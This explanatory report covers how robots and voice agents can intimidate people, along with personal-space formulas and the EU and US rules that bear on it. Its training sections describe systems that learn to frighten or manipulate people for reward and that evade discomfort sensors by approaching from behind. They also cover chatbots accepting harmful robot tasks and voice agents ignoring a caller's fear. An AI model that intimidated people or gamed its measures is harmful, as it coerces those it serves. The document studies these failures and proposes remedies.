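A simpler rule is to stop whenever anyone comes near. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company designed its robot models to stop work when they detect a person entering their operating area, though it does not offer this as a guaranteed safety-rated system. The rule suits an arm working at a bench, but a robot that has to approach patients could not do its job under it. Sermanet and colleagues likewise note that freezing around people might be desirable in a factory, while hospital robots need to work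 near them.

### What OpenAI's policy covers

The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI's models should behave. In the October 2025 version, the section on audio and video conversations states that spoken replies should be "contextually emotive", as if a person were speaking, and should fit the turn-taking of ordinary conversation. A separate guideline against condescension states that the voice's prosody should convey a level of engagement suited to the context.

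The audio guidelines contain no limit on loudness, harshness or menace. The default tone is professional and courteous, which should rule out the phone agent's hard voice, but users and developers can change that default. A lender that wants its agent to sound stern could argue that sternness is appropriate to the context of an unpaid bill, and nothing in the audio guidelines clearly settles the argument.

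OpenAI's *realtime prompting guide* for developers of voice agents recommends that prompts include a section on personality and tone. One of its examples has the model turn "very angry". An angry voice is useful in a game or in training people to handle difficult customers, and a complete ban would rule out these uses. A narrower rule could forbid anger towards a person who hasn't chosen to hear it.

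The *Model Spec* directs the assistant to pick up where it left off if a user interrupts by accident, perhaps to say goodbye to someone else in the room. It has no guideline about the assistant interrupting the user, though OpenAI has worked on that problem in the product. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* describes new voice models meant to improve on an earlier mode that often cut people off.

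OpenAI wrote a guideline that an assistant should say goodbye when the user does. Although it was meant for friendlier conversations, it also helps against persistence. A phone agent that followed it would let the customer end the call without asking for the money again.

OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026. The main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own abilities, not voice.

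A policy for the phone agent could be much more specific. For example, it could require the agent to wait 1.2 seconds before treating an answer as finished, stop talking within a second when the customer speaks, and ask for payment no more than twice per call. Anyone with a recording could check whether the agent had complied. But such a policy would barely cover tone, on which the listeners in Tompkinson's experiments disagreed widely.

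### Personal space as a cost

Roboticists usually write personal space as a cost function, a formula that gives each position around a person a number for how uncomfortable a robot would make them there. A common version uses a bell-shaped curve:

discomfort = exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the person in metres, and σ sets how far the discomfort spreads. The result is 1 at the person's position and approaches 0 as distance increases. Because σ differs by direction, the zone is egg-shaped. *Beyond the Plane* (Ribeiro and Macharet, 2025) uses the following values of σ for someone standing still, taken from earlier work by Kirby.

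| Where the robot is | σ | Discomfort at 0.5 m | Discomfort at 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front | 0.50 m | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| To the side | 0.33 m | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Behind | 0.25 m | 0.14 | 0.0003 |

For a robot half a metre in front of a person, the formula gives exp(−0.25 ÷ 0.5), or 0.61. Ribeiro and Macharet also extend the zone further forwards, as if the person were walking at 1 m/s.

The curve puts discomfort lowest behind the person, but Neggers and colleagues found the opposite when they had robots pass people. A hospital robot that followed the curve would drive close behind a patient's chair. The formula may suit pedestrians, who mainly need clear space ahead, better than people who can't turn round.

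A planner also has to weigh discomfort against time. Suppose the short route takes the hospital robot half a metre in front of a patient for two seconds, and a detour takes four seconds longer. If the planner multiplies discomfort by its duration, the short route scores 0.61 × 2, or about 1.2. The robot will take the detour only if the engineer sets each unit of discomfort equal to more than about 3.3 seconds of delay. With a weight of 1, the robot would drive past the patient even though it has a model of personal space.

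Unlike a limit, a cost lets the robot go ahead with a behaviour if it has a good enough reason. This is reasonable in a crowded corridor, where keeping a fixed distance from everyone could leave the robot stuck. For serious intimidation, such as driving fast at someone's chair, a fixed limit seems safer.

### Discomfort by height

The usual cost functions treat a person as a point on the floor, so they score a robot hand beside someone's knee the same as one beside their face. Ribeiro and Macharet added height. They found no comprehensive measurements of how discomfort varies with height, so they used the limits in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots, on how much pressure a robot may put on each part of the body. They assumed that people want robots to stay further from parts that tolerate less pressure.

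They divided the lowest limit, 65 newtons per square centimetre for the head, by the lowest limit in each of the other regions.

| Region | Pressure limit (N/cm²) | Discomfort | Height on a 1.75 m person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 65 | 1.00 | 1.58 m |
| Torso | 110 | 0.59 | 1.10 m |
| Hips | 140 | 0.46 | 0.75 m |
| Legs | 130 | 0.50 | 0.25 m |

They also set discomfort to 1 at floor level, to keep robots away from people's feet, and to 0 at 75 cm above the head.

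To get a smooth curve, the model takes a weighted average of these values. Each region's weight follows another bell-shaped curve that peaks at that region's height. A hand at head height has a discomfort value of 0.90 rather than 1 because the torso's lower value pulls the average down. At hip height, the value is 0.51.

The model then multiplies the values for height and floor position and takes the square root. If the hand is half a metre in front of the person, where the floor formula above gives 0.61, the result is √(0.61 × 0.90) = 0.74 at head height and √(0.61 × 0.51) = 0.56 at hip height. Finally, the model rescales its results so that the highest is 1. A planner using these numbers would keep the robot's arm low, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that people let the robot come closer when its arms were down.

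But the pressure that bruises someone is a poor guide to what unsettles them. By this model, a robot hand approaching a patient's lap would be slightly less disturbing than one approaching their shin, which seems unlikely. One participant in the Spot experiment disliked the robot at eye level because it seemed to look at them, which is unrelated to how easily a face bruises. The earlier drone experiments that Ribeiro and Macharet review do not support the model either. Some found no preference about height, one found that people preferred a drone between chest and eye level, and others found they preferred it higher.

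Ribeiro and Macharet have yet to test the model on people, though they plan to. The model ignores speed, so it gives the same result for a hand resting beside someone's head as for one swinging past it. It adapts to a person's height, but that isn't enough for a seated patient, because sitting puts the knees and lap much further forward.

### Adding perception to physical safety

Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, do include speed. Their safety index runs from 0, for least safe, to 1. When the robot and the person are getting closer, the formula is:

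index = [(d − v² ÷ 2A − 0.46) ÷ (3.7 − 0.46)]^ρ

Here d is the distance between the robot and the person, v is their closing speed, and A is the robot's maximum braking deceleration. The term v² ÷ 2A is the distance the robot needs to stop. The other two numbers, in metres, are the edges of Hall's intimate and public zones. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. The exponent ρ adjusts the index to the individual and is higher for a more cautious person.

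Suppose the hospital robot is 2 m away, approaching at 1 m/s, and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 0.5 m to stop, so the part in brackets is (2 − 0.5 − 0.46) ÷ 3.24, or 0.32. With ρ = 1, the index is also 0.32. Even a robot standing still at 2 m scores 0.48, so a hospital that required at least 0.5 would not allow the calm robot to stop where it does.

To find each person's ρ, Pandey and colleagues simulated a medical evacuation with 61 participants (average age 20). The robot collected and transported 31 participants who played casualties, while the other 30 played bystanders and watched it pass. It drove itself at 0.3 or 0.75 m/s, or a hidden operator drove it at 0.5 m/s. After each trip, participants rated how safe they had felt, and the researchers chose the ρ that best matched each person's ratings to the robot's recorded distance and speed.

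The average ρ was 0.29 for casualties and 0.97 for bystanders, and the most cautious bystander had a ρ of 2.87. For the same approach by the hospital robot, those values give indexes of 0.72, 0.33 and 0.04, so that approach could count as fairly safe for one person and almost completely unsafe for another.

Casualties rated the robot less safe than bystanders did (4.23 against 5.46 on a seven-point scale), despite their low average ρ. The robot had to come right up to the casualties to collect them, so ρ probably reflects how much closeness they accepted for that purpose. A patient waiting for a scan might accept the hospital robot's approach for the same reason and still dislike it.

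Pandey and colleagues also conclude that casualties felt less safe on the second trial, because their average index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. But the casualties' own ratings of the trip rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5. Each person had a single ρ for the whole session, so their index could change only if the robot's distance or speed changed. The ratings are better evidence of how people felt, and suggest the casualties got used to the robot.

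This example shows a risk of putting perception into a formula. Because the index has "perceived safety" in its name, researchers may report it in place of what people said. The robot in the experiment used ρ = 1 for everyone while driving, so nobody has yet used this index to show that adjusting the robot to each person makes people more comfortable.

### Machinery law in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, comes closest of any law to covering a frightening robot. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. The EU set that date in a correction in July 2023, although Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026) still gives 14 January.

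The regulation's section on ergonomics requires manufacturers to eliminate or minimise the "physical and psychological stress faced by the operator". Where relevant, they must also adapt machines with self-evolving behaviour to respond to people appropriately, including through "gestures, facial expressions or body movement", and to make their planned actions clear to operators.

These duties protect operators, whom the regulation defines as people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A nurse who sends the robot on its errands is probably an operator, but the patient in the chair isn't.

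A second provision, on moving parts, should help the patient more. It requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact, and psychological stress from interacting with the machine, in ways suited to spaces that people and machines share. The wording isn't limited to operators, but the duties apply only where there is a hazard, meaning a possible source of injury or damage to health. Repeated fear on a cardiac ward might well meet that definition, though a moment's fright might not.

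The intimidating hospital robot could therefore breach the regulation without touching anyone, particularly if its manufacturer never considered how patients would react to a fast approach. The case is weaker if the manufacturer supplied a robot that moved calmly and the ward manager raised its top speed. The regulation covers "substantial modification" after sale, but only when the change is unforeseen, creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and requires new protective measures. Raising the speed in the manufacturer's own settings menu would probably not count.

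The regulation sets no maximum speed or minimum distance for avoiding stress and leaves those details to technical standards. According to *Signed, sealed, delivered*, published by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, the formal request for standards under the regulation covers the ergonomics of psychological stress and mental workload. If the resulting standards include numbers for mobile robots, it will be much easier to tell whether a robot's approach is lawful.

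The European Union's machinery regulation excludes machines specially designed for the police or the military, as well as many household appliances. It could therefore exclude a patrol robot built for police work, but it would cover one built for a private car park. It doesn't cover the phone agent, which has no moving parts and so isn't machinery.

The EU's AI Act would have added duties for AI that controls the safety of machines. But Ståhl and Romani (2026) report in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the EU took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules in May 2026. The European Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation.

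### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, including the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This ban applies when the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A company can breach it without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour if its AI has that effect.

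Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban, background sounds that make users anxious can be a form of manipulation, and harm can be psychological or financial as well as physical. A voice agent could therefore break the law because of how it sounds, regardless of what it says.

Because the ban requires significant harm, it would still not cover most intimidating machines. A patient who goes for a scan that a doctor ordered has probably not suffered significant harm, however unpleasant the robot was. The phone agent's customer might have, if the hard voice frightened them into paying with the rent money. A second ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It might fit the customer's case better, but it also requires actual or likely significant harm.

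Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*.

Another part of the Act may affect the phone agent more often. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that, since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Luo and colleagues found that AI callers were far less persuasive when they began by saying they were AI. Disclosure may make customers more willing to hang up, though it doesn't make the voice gentler.

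### Robot safety standards

ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, such as machines that fetch things in people's homes or help them walk, but not medical devices. It includes mental stress among the hazards that a manufacturer should assess, so a robot that frightens people without touching them could fail to meet the standard. It sets no fixed distance or volume at which stress becomes unacceptable, which leaves much to the manufacturer's judgment.

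ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and now includes limits on force and pressure from ISO/TS 15066, the specification that Ribeiro and Macharet used. The standard is mainly meant to prevent injury, so an industrial arm that alarms everyone near it could still meet those limits if it always stops in time.

Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Manufacturers often follow standards anyway, because doing so is the easiest way to show they have met their legal duties.

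### Repeated debt collection calls

Regulation F, a US federal rule that took effect in 2021, limits how often a debt collector can call. A collector is presumed to be harassing a person if the collector calls more than seven times in seven days about a particular debt, or calls again within seven days of speaking to the person about that debt. The collector can try to rebut the presumption.

If the customer answers and says "not today", the phone agent should generally wait a week before calling again. But the rule counts calls, so an agent could ask "Would you like to settle this today?" ten times in one conversation, in a harsh voice, and stay within the numerical limit.

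The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 forbids conduct whose natural consequence is to harass, oppress or abuse someone, which could include using a menacing voice or repeating a question until the person gives in. A court would have to decide how menacing a voice must be to break the law, probably from recordings. The Act mainly covers companies that collect debts for others. It usually doesn't cover a lender that uses a voice agent to call its own customers in its own name, although state laws may apply.

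### Assault by gesture

In English and American law, a person can commit assault without touching anyone. Making someone expect immediate unlawful contact is generally enough, if done on purpose or, in English criminal law, recklessly. Raising a fist can be assault, and so can pointing an unloaded gun at someone who thinks it is loaded. A robot's physical harmlessness would therefore be no defence if the person it frightened didn't know it was harmless.

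It can be difficult to find someone with the state of mind that assault requires. If a hospital porter took remote control of the robot and drove it at a patient as a joke, the porter could be guilty of assault. If the robot rushed at the patient because of a badly chosen setting, probably nobody would be guilty, though the patient might be able to sue the hospital for negligence. The humanoid that scared a woman in Macau is a harder case, because its operator may have raised its arms to signal surrender.

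Silence on a phone call can be an assault if it makes the victim fear immediate violence. Britain's highest court accepted this in *R v Ireland* in 1997, when it upheld the conviction of a man whose repeated silent calls left three women with psychiatric illnesses. The phone agent's long pause is unlikely to qualify, because a customer who fears for their credit rating doesn't expect immediate violence.

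### Different people, cultures and tasks

Most of these rules depend on what counts as too close, too loud or too stressful, which varies from person to person. In the evacuation experiment, ρ varied so much that no single speed and distance would have suited everyone.

Cultural differences make these limits harder to write. Hall's distances describe North Americans, and a silence that seems pointed in one country may be ordinary in another. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend one constitution for all robots because the rules need adapting to different laws and cultures. But a hospital in a large city has patients from many cultures, and guessing a patient's preferences from their nationality would create other problems.

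Limits on a robot's distance, volume and speed should also depend on its task and on the person it is dealing with. A casualty has to let a robot come close, and a robot should speak louder to a patient who is hard of hearing than it does near one who is asleep. A robot evacuating a burning ward should be louder and faster than one announcing a meal.

One solution is to choose a limit that satisfies most people, as Gao and colleagues did with their 80% boundary. If 30 patients encounter the hospital robot each day, about six would still want it further away. Another solution is to sort people into types. Pandey and colleagues found four groups among the casualties and five among the bystanders, but some had only two or three members, so another sample might well produce different groups.

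A robot could also learn each person's preferences, but this takes several encounters and honest ratings, and many patients go home after a day or two. The information could be misused. A hospital that sees a low ρ knows that a patient doesn't mind the robot coming close, but a lender with a similar number for voices would know how much pressure each customer puts up with before hanging up.

It may be simpler to start with a cautious setting and let people change it. The robot could stop at 2 m and ask "May I come closer?" before moving. This would also follow a rule on getting consent before acting, from one of Google DeepMind's constitutions. Some patients will say yes out of politeness. The hospital can set a few limits in advance that needn't depend on anyone's preferences. The robot should never park between a patient and the door, and it should back away when someone tells it to.

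## How training can produce intimidation or reduce it

A system that learns from its own results can settle on behaviour that nobody considered, whereas an engineer sets a robot's speed or volume limit in advance. In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that brought higher rewards. If the reward depends on getting people to act, and frightening people makes more of them act, the software will tend to frighten them even if nothing in its code mentions fear.

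### A robot that clears a waiting room

In an invented example, a hospital uses a robot to clear a waiting room at closing time. The robot can stop two metres from each person and ask them to leave, or it can come within arm's reach and say the same words. Discomfort ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (terror).

| Approach | People who leave | Average discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60% | 0.1 |
| Close | 75% | 0.5 |

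If the robot gets a reward of 1 for each person who leaves and 0 for each who stays, the calm approach averages 0.60 and the close one 0.75, so the software learns to use the close one. It would need to try each approach on roughly 150 people to detect the difference reliably, which could take only days in a busy hospital.

The hospital can subtract a penalty for discomfort:

reward = share who leave − w × average discomfort

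The weight w is how much the hospital cares about discomfort compared with having an empty room. The close approach scores higher at w = 0.2, by 0.65 to 0.58, but the calm one scores higher at w = 0.5, by 0.55 to 0.50. The scores are equal at w = 0.375, where 0.60 − 0.1w = 0.75 − 0.5w, and above that the robot switches to the calm approach.

The 75% is an assumption, and experiments on whether fear makes people comply gave mixed results. If the close approach persuaded fewer people than the calm one, the software would stop using it even without a penalty for intimidation. But a system that adapts to each person wouldn't need fear to work on average, because it could learn to be calm with most people and frightening with the few who comply when scared.

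### When the hospital measures discomfort badly

The robot has to estimate discomfort from evidence such as facial expressions, complaints or questionnaires. Suppose it counts only visible flinching, so it records too little discomfort for the close approach. The table shows how large w then has to be before the robot switches to the calm approach, if the reading for the calm approach stays at 0.1.

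| Recorded discomfort of the close approach | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | More than 0.375 |
| 0.3 | More than 0.75 |
| 0.2 | More than 1.5 |
| 0.1 | No weight is enough |

A hospital that chose w = 0.5 using the correct figures would get the close approach if its cameras recorded 0.3. The result could be worse if the software classifies stillness as calm, because some frightened people freeze. It might then record 0.05 for the close approach, and raising w would make the close approach look even better.

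Training can also reinforce behaviour that frightens people in ways the sensors miss, because the software keeps whatever scores well. A robot penalised for frightened faces might learn to approach people from behind, where it can't see their faces. According to Neggers and colleagues, that is also where people least like a robot to pass. A phone agent penalised for fear in the customer's voice might learn to talk so much that the customer hardly speaks.

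Averaging discomfort readings can obscure differences between people, even when every reading is accurate. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone is rather uneasy, or that half the people are fine and the other half are terrified.

### Cars that make drivers give way

The closest real demonstration comes from driving simulators. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner that accounts for how a human driver will react to a self-driving car. Earlier planners mostly predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way.

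The method has three steps:

1. The researchers record people driving in a simulator and work backwards from their behaviour to what they seem to want, such as keeping up speed and avoiding collisions. This is called inverse reinforcement learning.
2. For each path the car could take, the planner calculates the driver's best response.
3. The planner chooses the path that gives the car the highest reward once the driver has responded.

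In symbols, where R is a reward and u a series of steering and speed commands:

driver's response to the car = the u(driver) that maximises R(driver)

car's plan = the u(car) that maximises R(car), given that response

The planner produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car cut in front of a driver to slow them down or to reach its own goal faster. It blocked two lanes so that the driver moved to a third, and it backed up slightly at an intersection so that the driver would go first.

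The car learned only a model of the driver and used it to plan these manoeuvres, whereas the waiting-room robot would discover its own by trial and error. In the tests with ten human drivers, Sadigh and colleagues also rewarded the car for an effect they had chosen, such as making the human slow down, and the planner worked out how to produce it. Drivers did slow down significantly. With a simulated driver, however, a reward for getting somewhere quickly was enough to make the car cut in.

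The car's reward already included avoiding collisions, but it still cut in because its model predicted that the driver would brake in time. A penalty for physical harm may therefore do little to prevent intimidation.

Sadigh and colleagues didn't measure fear, and a driver may brake simply to avoid a crash. Backing up to let someone through is also polite. In a later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh describes the resulting behaviour favourably, as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) says more bluntly that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" what the human driver does.

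A car can also press people to test how they respond. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a second version of the method, in which the car inches forward at an intersection to test whether it can go. The car uses the other driver's reaction to help estimate their driving style and attentiveness. In the simulation in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car first probed how fast the driver behind wanted to go. If the driver wanted to go fast, the car braked to block them until they changed lanes. A phone agent could do the same by using a slightly harder tone at the start of a call and noting whether the customer becomes more agreeable.

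### How drivers felt about such a car

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) tested a modified version of the 2016 planner on 20 people, who drove in pairs in virtual reality. One car was joining a highway and the other was already on it. Each person drove 40 trials and believed the other participant was always driving the other car, but the planner drove it in half the trials.

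By the usual measures, the planner did nearly as well as a human. Cars collided in about 3% of trials with the planner and 1% of trials between people. That difference could be due to chance, and there was little difference in who went first. But people spent longer watching the planner's car, and they reported feeling safe less often by the end of the merge. Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. One described the planner's cars as "aggressive, reckless".

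Of those 13 people, seven said they became more cautious and five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead. The same driving made some people give way and others push back, much as reactance theory would predict.

It isn't clear that aggression was the main problem. Others complained that the cars changed speed abruptly or seemed indecisive. Scarì and colleagues had also retuned the planner's reward, and their simulator had no rear-view mirrors. Still, measuring only collisions and merges would have missed the effect on people.

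### A penalty for discourtesy

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, added something like the penalty in the waiting-room example. Without it, their simulated car accelerated into a small gap, "scaring the human driver to brake". They then had the planner calculate how much worse off it made the driver:

discourtesy = the larger of 0 and (driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative)

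The driver's cost function covers safety, speed, comfort and distance from the goal. The planner multiplies discourtesy by a weight and adds the result to the car's own cost function. As the weight rose, the car left a larger gap when it merged and the driver braked less. When the driver started out slightly faster, the courteous car waited and merged behind.

"The alternative" can mean several things, rather like the baselines philosophers use to tell threats from offers. Sun and colleagues tried three: the robot car isn't there, it does all it can to help the driver, or it carries on as it was. In one simulation, a driver wanted to turn right as the robot car approached from the left. When the alternative was carrying on, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the robot car incurred no courtesy penalty for going first. Under the other two alternatives, the robot car slowed down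 and let the driver turn.

The choice of comparison would matter a great deal for the hospital robot. If it has already parked in front of the door, "carrying on as it was" means staying there, so blocking the patient's way out would count as courteous. Comparing the patient's position with what it would be if the robot weren't in the room would reveal the obstruction.

The driver in these simulations was software, so nobody was scared. The penalty also measured inconvenience, which is easier to calculate than fear. A patient who gets up at once may be terrified even if they lose no time.

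### People who meet the robot again

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that robots using a standard planning method lost influence over people as they learned to anticipate the robots' actions. Robots designed to be less predictable kept their influence longer.

This is worrying for anyone who meets the same robot every day. If a hospital rewarded its robot for a patient's compliance over the whole stay, the robot might learn to be unpredictable, which was one of the things that bothered Scarì's drivers.

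In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) take a broader approach, in which the robot keeps estimating how each person is changing. They tested it on 11 people with a drone and 20 in a driving simulator. Over more than 25 encounters, their method influenced people more reliably than earlier ones. They define influence as robot behaviour that changes what a person does in a way that raises the robot's reward, whether or not the change is good for the person. They warn that robots will harm people if nobody regulates this influence.

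They also note that human drivers may start driving aggressively around a self-driving car that always yields. A similar problem is easier to tolerate in a hospital. Patients who learn that the robot will back off may refuse it more often, but they were already entitled to refuse.

### Has any deployed system learned to intimidate?

There seems to be no public report of a deployed robot or voice agent that learned by itself to intimidate people. The driving experiments all took place in simulators, and several had no human drivers.

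The lack of reports is only weak evidence that training hasn't made agents intimidating. If a phone agent learned to use a hard voice because it brought in more money, the lender would see payments rise and might have no reason to listen to the calls. Companies also do some of this selection by hand, as in Jia and colleagues' comparison of chatbot voices.

### Copying people

Many systems learn by imitation, adjusting themselves until their output resembles recordings of people. If a lender trains a speech model on its collectors' calls, the model will learn to reproduce the harsh voices as well as the gentle ones, because the training measures only how closely the output matches the recordings and doesn't account for how the customers felt.

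A robot that copies a person's manner can also have that person's effect on others. When Mizumaru and colleagues had a robot approach pedestrians the way a guard does before telling someone off, more of them complied.

Selecting recordings by their outcome can have the same effect as rewarding the agent for that outcome. Suppose, as another invented example, that collectors sound harsh in 10% of calls, and that 30% of harsh calls end in payment compared with 20% of the rest. If the lender trains its agent only on successful calls, about 14% of them will be harsh. If it then trains on the agent's own successful calls, the share rises to 20%. After six rounds it would be about 56%, even though nobody had asked for a harsher voice.

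Language models learn prejudices from human writing, and these can affect a robot's delivery too. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues had two models choose a robot's facial expression for people described by a single characteristic. Mistral 7B, a small open model, chose disgust for Iraqi, Muslim, Jewish and Christian people and fear for Arab people. GPT-3.5 usually chose happiness or surprise, but it chose sadness for some groups, including blind and paralysed people.

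Mistral 7B was also likely to rate Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high security risks. A patrol robot that used these ratings to decide whom to approach would intimidate some groups far more than others. Both models are now old, and Azeem and colleagues tested them with short prompts rather than on real robots.

People also have good manners to copy. Sun and colleagues found that adding courtesy to their driving model made its predictions significantly closer to how people drove in recorded traffic. A car trained on such recordings might learn some of that courtesy.

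### Following instructions

A machine can also intimidate people because someone tells it to. Azeem and colleagues tested this with four chatbots available in December 2023. They described a robot with arms, cameras and a voice, and had each chatbot rate the acceptability and feasibility of 31 harmful tasks, including forms of theft, workplace abuse and domestic abuse.

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
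|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |

The four chatbots rejected harmful tasks more readily when the task named the harm. All four called "sexual predation" unacceptable, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. All four also accepted taking away a person's mobility aid without permission, which can trap someone as effectively as blocking the door.

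Azeem and colleagues count a "feasible" rating as approval, which seems too strict, since a model can rate a crime as feasible and still refuse to help. The acceptability ratings are better evidence, though the researchers ran each task only once in each condition. Models stopped more of the harmful tasks when they also had to rate acceptability, so having a model judge an instruction before acting on it may help.

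Companies have since replaced these chatbots with far more capable models, so the counts don't show how current ones would do. But the gap between naming a harm and describing it is likely to be a particular problem for delivery. A model might refuse "Intimidate the patient" but accept "Drive to within half a metre of the chair at 1 m/s, stop in front of the door and wait." To recognise the harm in the second instruction, the model has to work out how someone sitting in the chair would experience it.

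### Training on people's preferences

One remedy is to have people compare deliveries and train the system towards the ones they prefer. Raters might hear two recordings of "Would you like to settle this today?" and pick the one they would rather receive. A second model then learns to give each recording a score that predicts their choices, usually with a formula like this:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

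If 73% of raters prefer the calm version, its score should be about 1 point higher than the other version's. If 90% prefer it, the gap should be about 2.2 points. The phone agent then trains with this score as all or part of its reward. Sadigh's overview describes a similar method for cars, in which people's preferences help set the weights on factors such as speed and distance.

Raters need to hear the voice or see the robot move to judge whether it is intimidating. Even then, a paid rater doesn't owe the lender money and may find a brisk voice efficient when a borrower might find it intimidating. Former patients, or people who have been in debt, would probably make better raters.

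When raters choose between two versions of a voice, their choices also don't show how strongly they feel. A brisk voice that 90% of raters slightly prefer would win easily even if it frightened the other 10%. A company could ask a separate question, such as "Would this call scare you?", and reject any voice that scares more than a few people, even if most raters prefer it.

### Limits that training can't trade away

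A penalty won't stop a robot from frightening people if doing so works well enough. With w = 0.5, the waiting-room robot would return to the close approach if that approach moved 85% of people instead of 75%, because it would then score 0.60, compared with 0.55 for the calm approach.

Engineers can put a fixed limit in the controller, outside the part that learns, so that the robot never stops within arm's reach, regardless of its training. They can also apply the limit during training, so that the robot can't learn from the effects of a closer approach.

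The robot may still learn to pressure people in other ways. If it can't come closer, it may speak louder, and if the hospital also limits its volume, it may repeat itself. Limits therefore work better when they cover distance, speed, loudness, timing and persistence together.

The hospital could also stop rewarding compliance and give the robot the same reward for a clear "no" as for a "yes", provided it had asked politely and passed the answer to a nurse. This would remove most of the robot's incentive to intimidate anyone, but it would also leave the robot with no incentive to get better at honest persuasion, such as explaining why the scan matters. That drawback may be acceptable on a ward, but a lender would find it harder to accept.

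### Voice systems that hear fear and ignore it

The last remedy is to have the machine back off when a person looks or sounds afraid. To do this, it has to recognise the fear and change its behaviour in response. Voice systems seem to be much better at recognising fear than at adjusting to it.

In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial systems that take in speech and reply in speech. In one scenario, the system played a bank officer checking a transfer of $8,400. The caller authorised it with the same opening words in either a calm or a frightened voice. A frightened voice could mean that someone was forcing the caller, and in that case the officer should have passed the call to other staff.

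Three of the systems approved the frightened caller's transfer in all five attempts, and the fourth approved it in four. In another scenario, all four played an emergency dispatcher, and they ended the call every time a crying caller insisted that everything was fine.

When Bartelds and colleagues asked whether the speaker sounded frightened or distressed, three of the four models answered yes far more often for the emotional recording than for the calm one. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, called both the frightened and the calm bank callers frightened every time. A language model given only the words never answered yes.

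The researchers then instructed the system to pay attention to how the caller sounded. In a stronger version, they also instructed it not to approve a transfer on words alone if the caller's tone suggested pressure. The table shows results for the frightened caller, out of five attempts.

| System | Approved without extra instructions | Escalated when told to pay attention | Escalated with the stronger instruction |
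|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The stronger instruction helped a lot in the transfer scenario, while each system still approved the calm caller's transfer four times out of five. Only telling GPT Realtime 2 to pay attention made it escalate three of the five calm calls too, so it had become more likely to escalate calls in general. In the dispatcher scenario, even the stronger instruction changed the outcome only once in 20 attempts, though the systems mentioned the caller's distress more often.

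Five attempts per condition is very few, and the callers' voices were synthetic, though human listeners recognised the emotion every time. The callers were also afraid of something other than the AI. But if a customer said "Fine, I'll pay" in a shaking voice, the phone agent would face much the same task, and on this evidence it would probably take the payment.

Systems that turn speech into text before deciding what to do can't react to a shaking voice unless a separate component detects it. For systems that receive the sound directly, Bartelds and colleagues cite two possible explanations. The models may still give more weight to words because they began as text models, or the part that processes sound may lose much of the vocal detail.

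### Writing the feeling down first

A second study, *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), suggests a fairly simple improvement. The researchers created 480 scenarios in which an assistant helps a simulated user choose from 11 options, such as flights. The user has three needs that they don't mention at first. In one version, they state an unmet need in words. In the other, they may say only "That could work..." in a hesitant voice, and the assistant has to realise that a need is still unmet.

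The table shows how often two models that accept audio found the best option in the hesitant version.

| What the model had to work with | Average success |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.3% |
| Transcript and audio | 15.1% |
| Transcript and the model's own written judgment of the audio | 39.6% |
| Transcript and the correct judgment | 40.5% |

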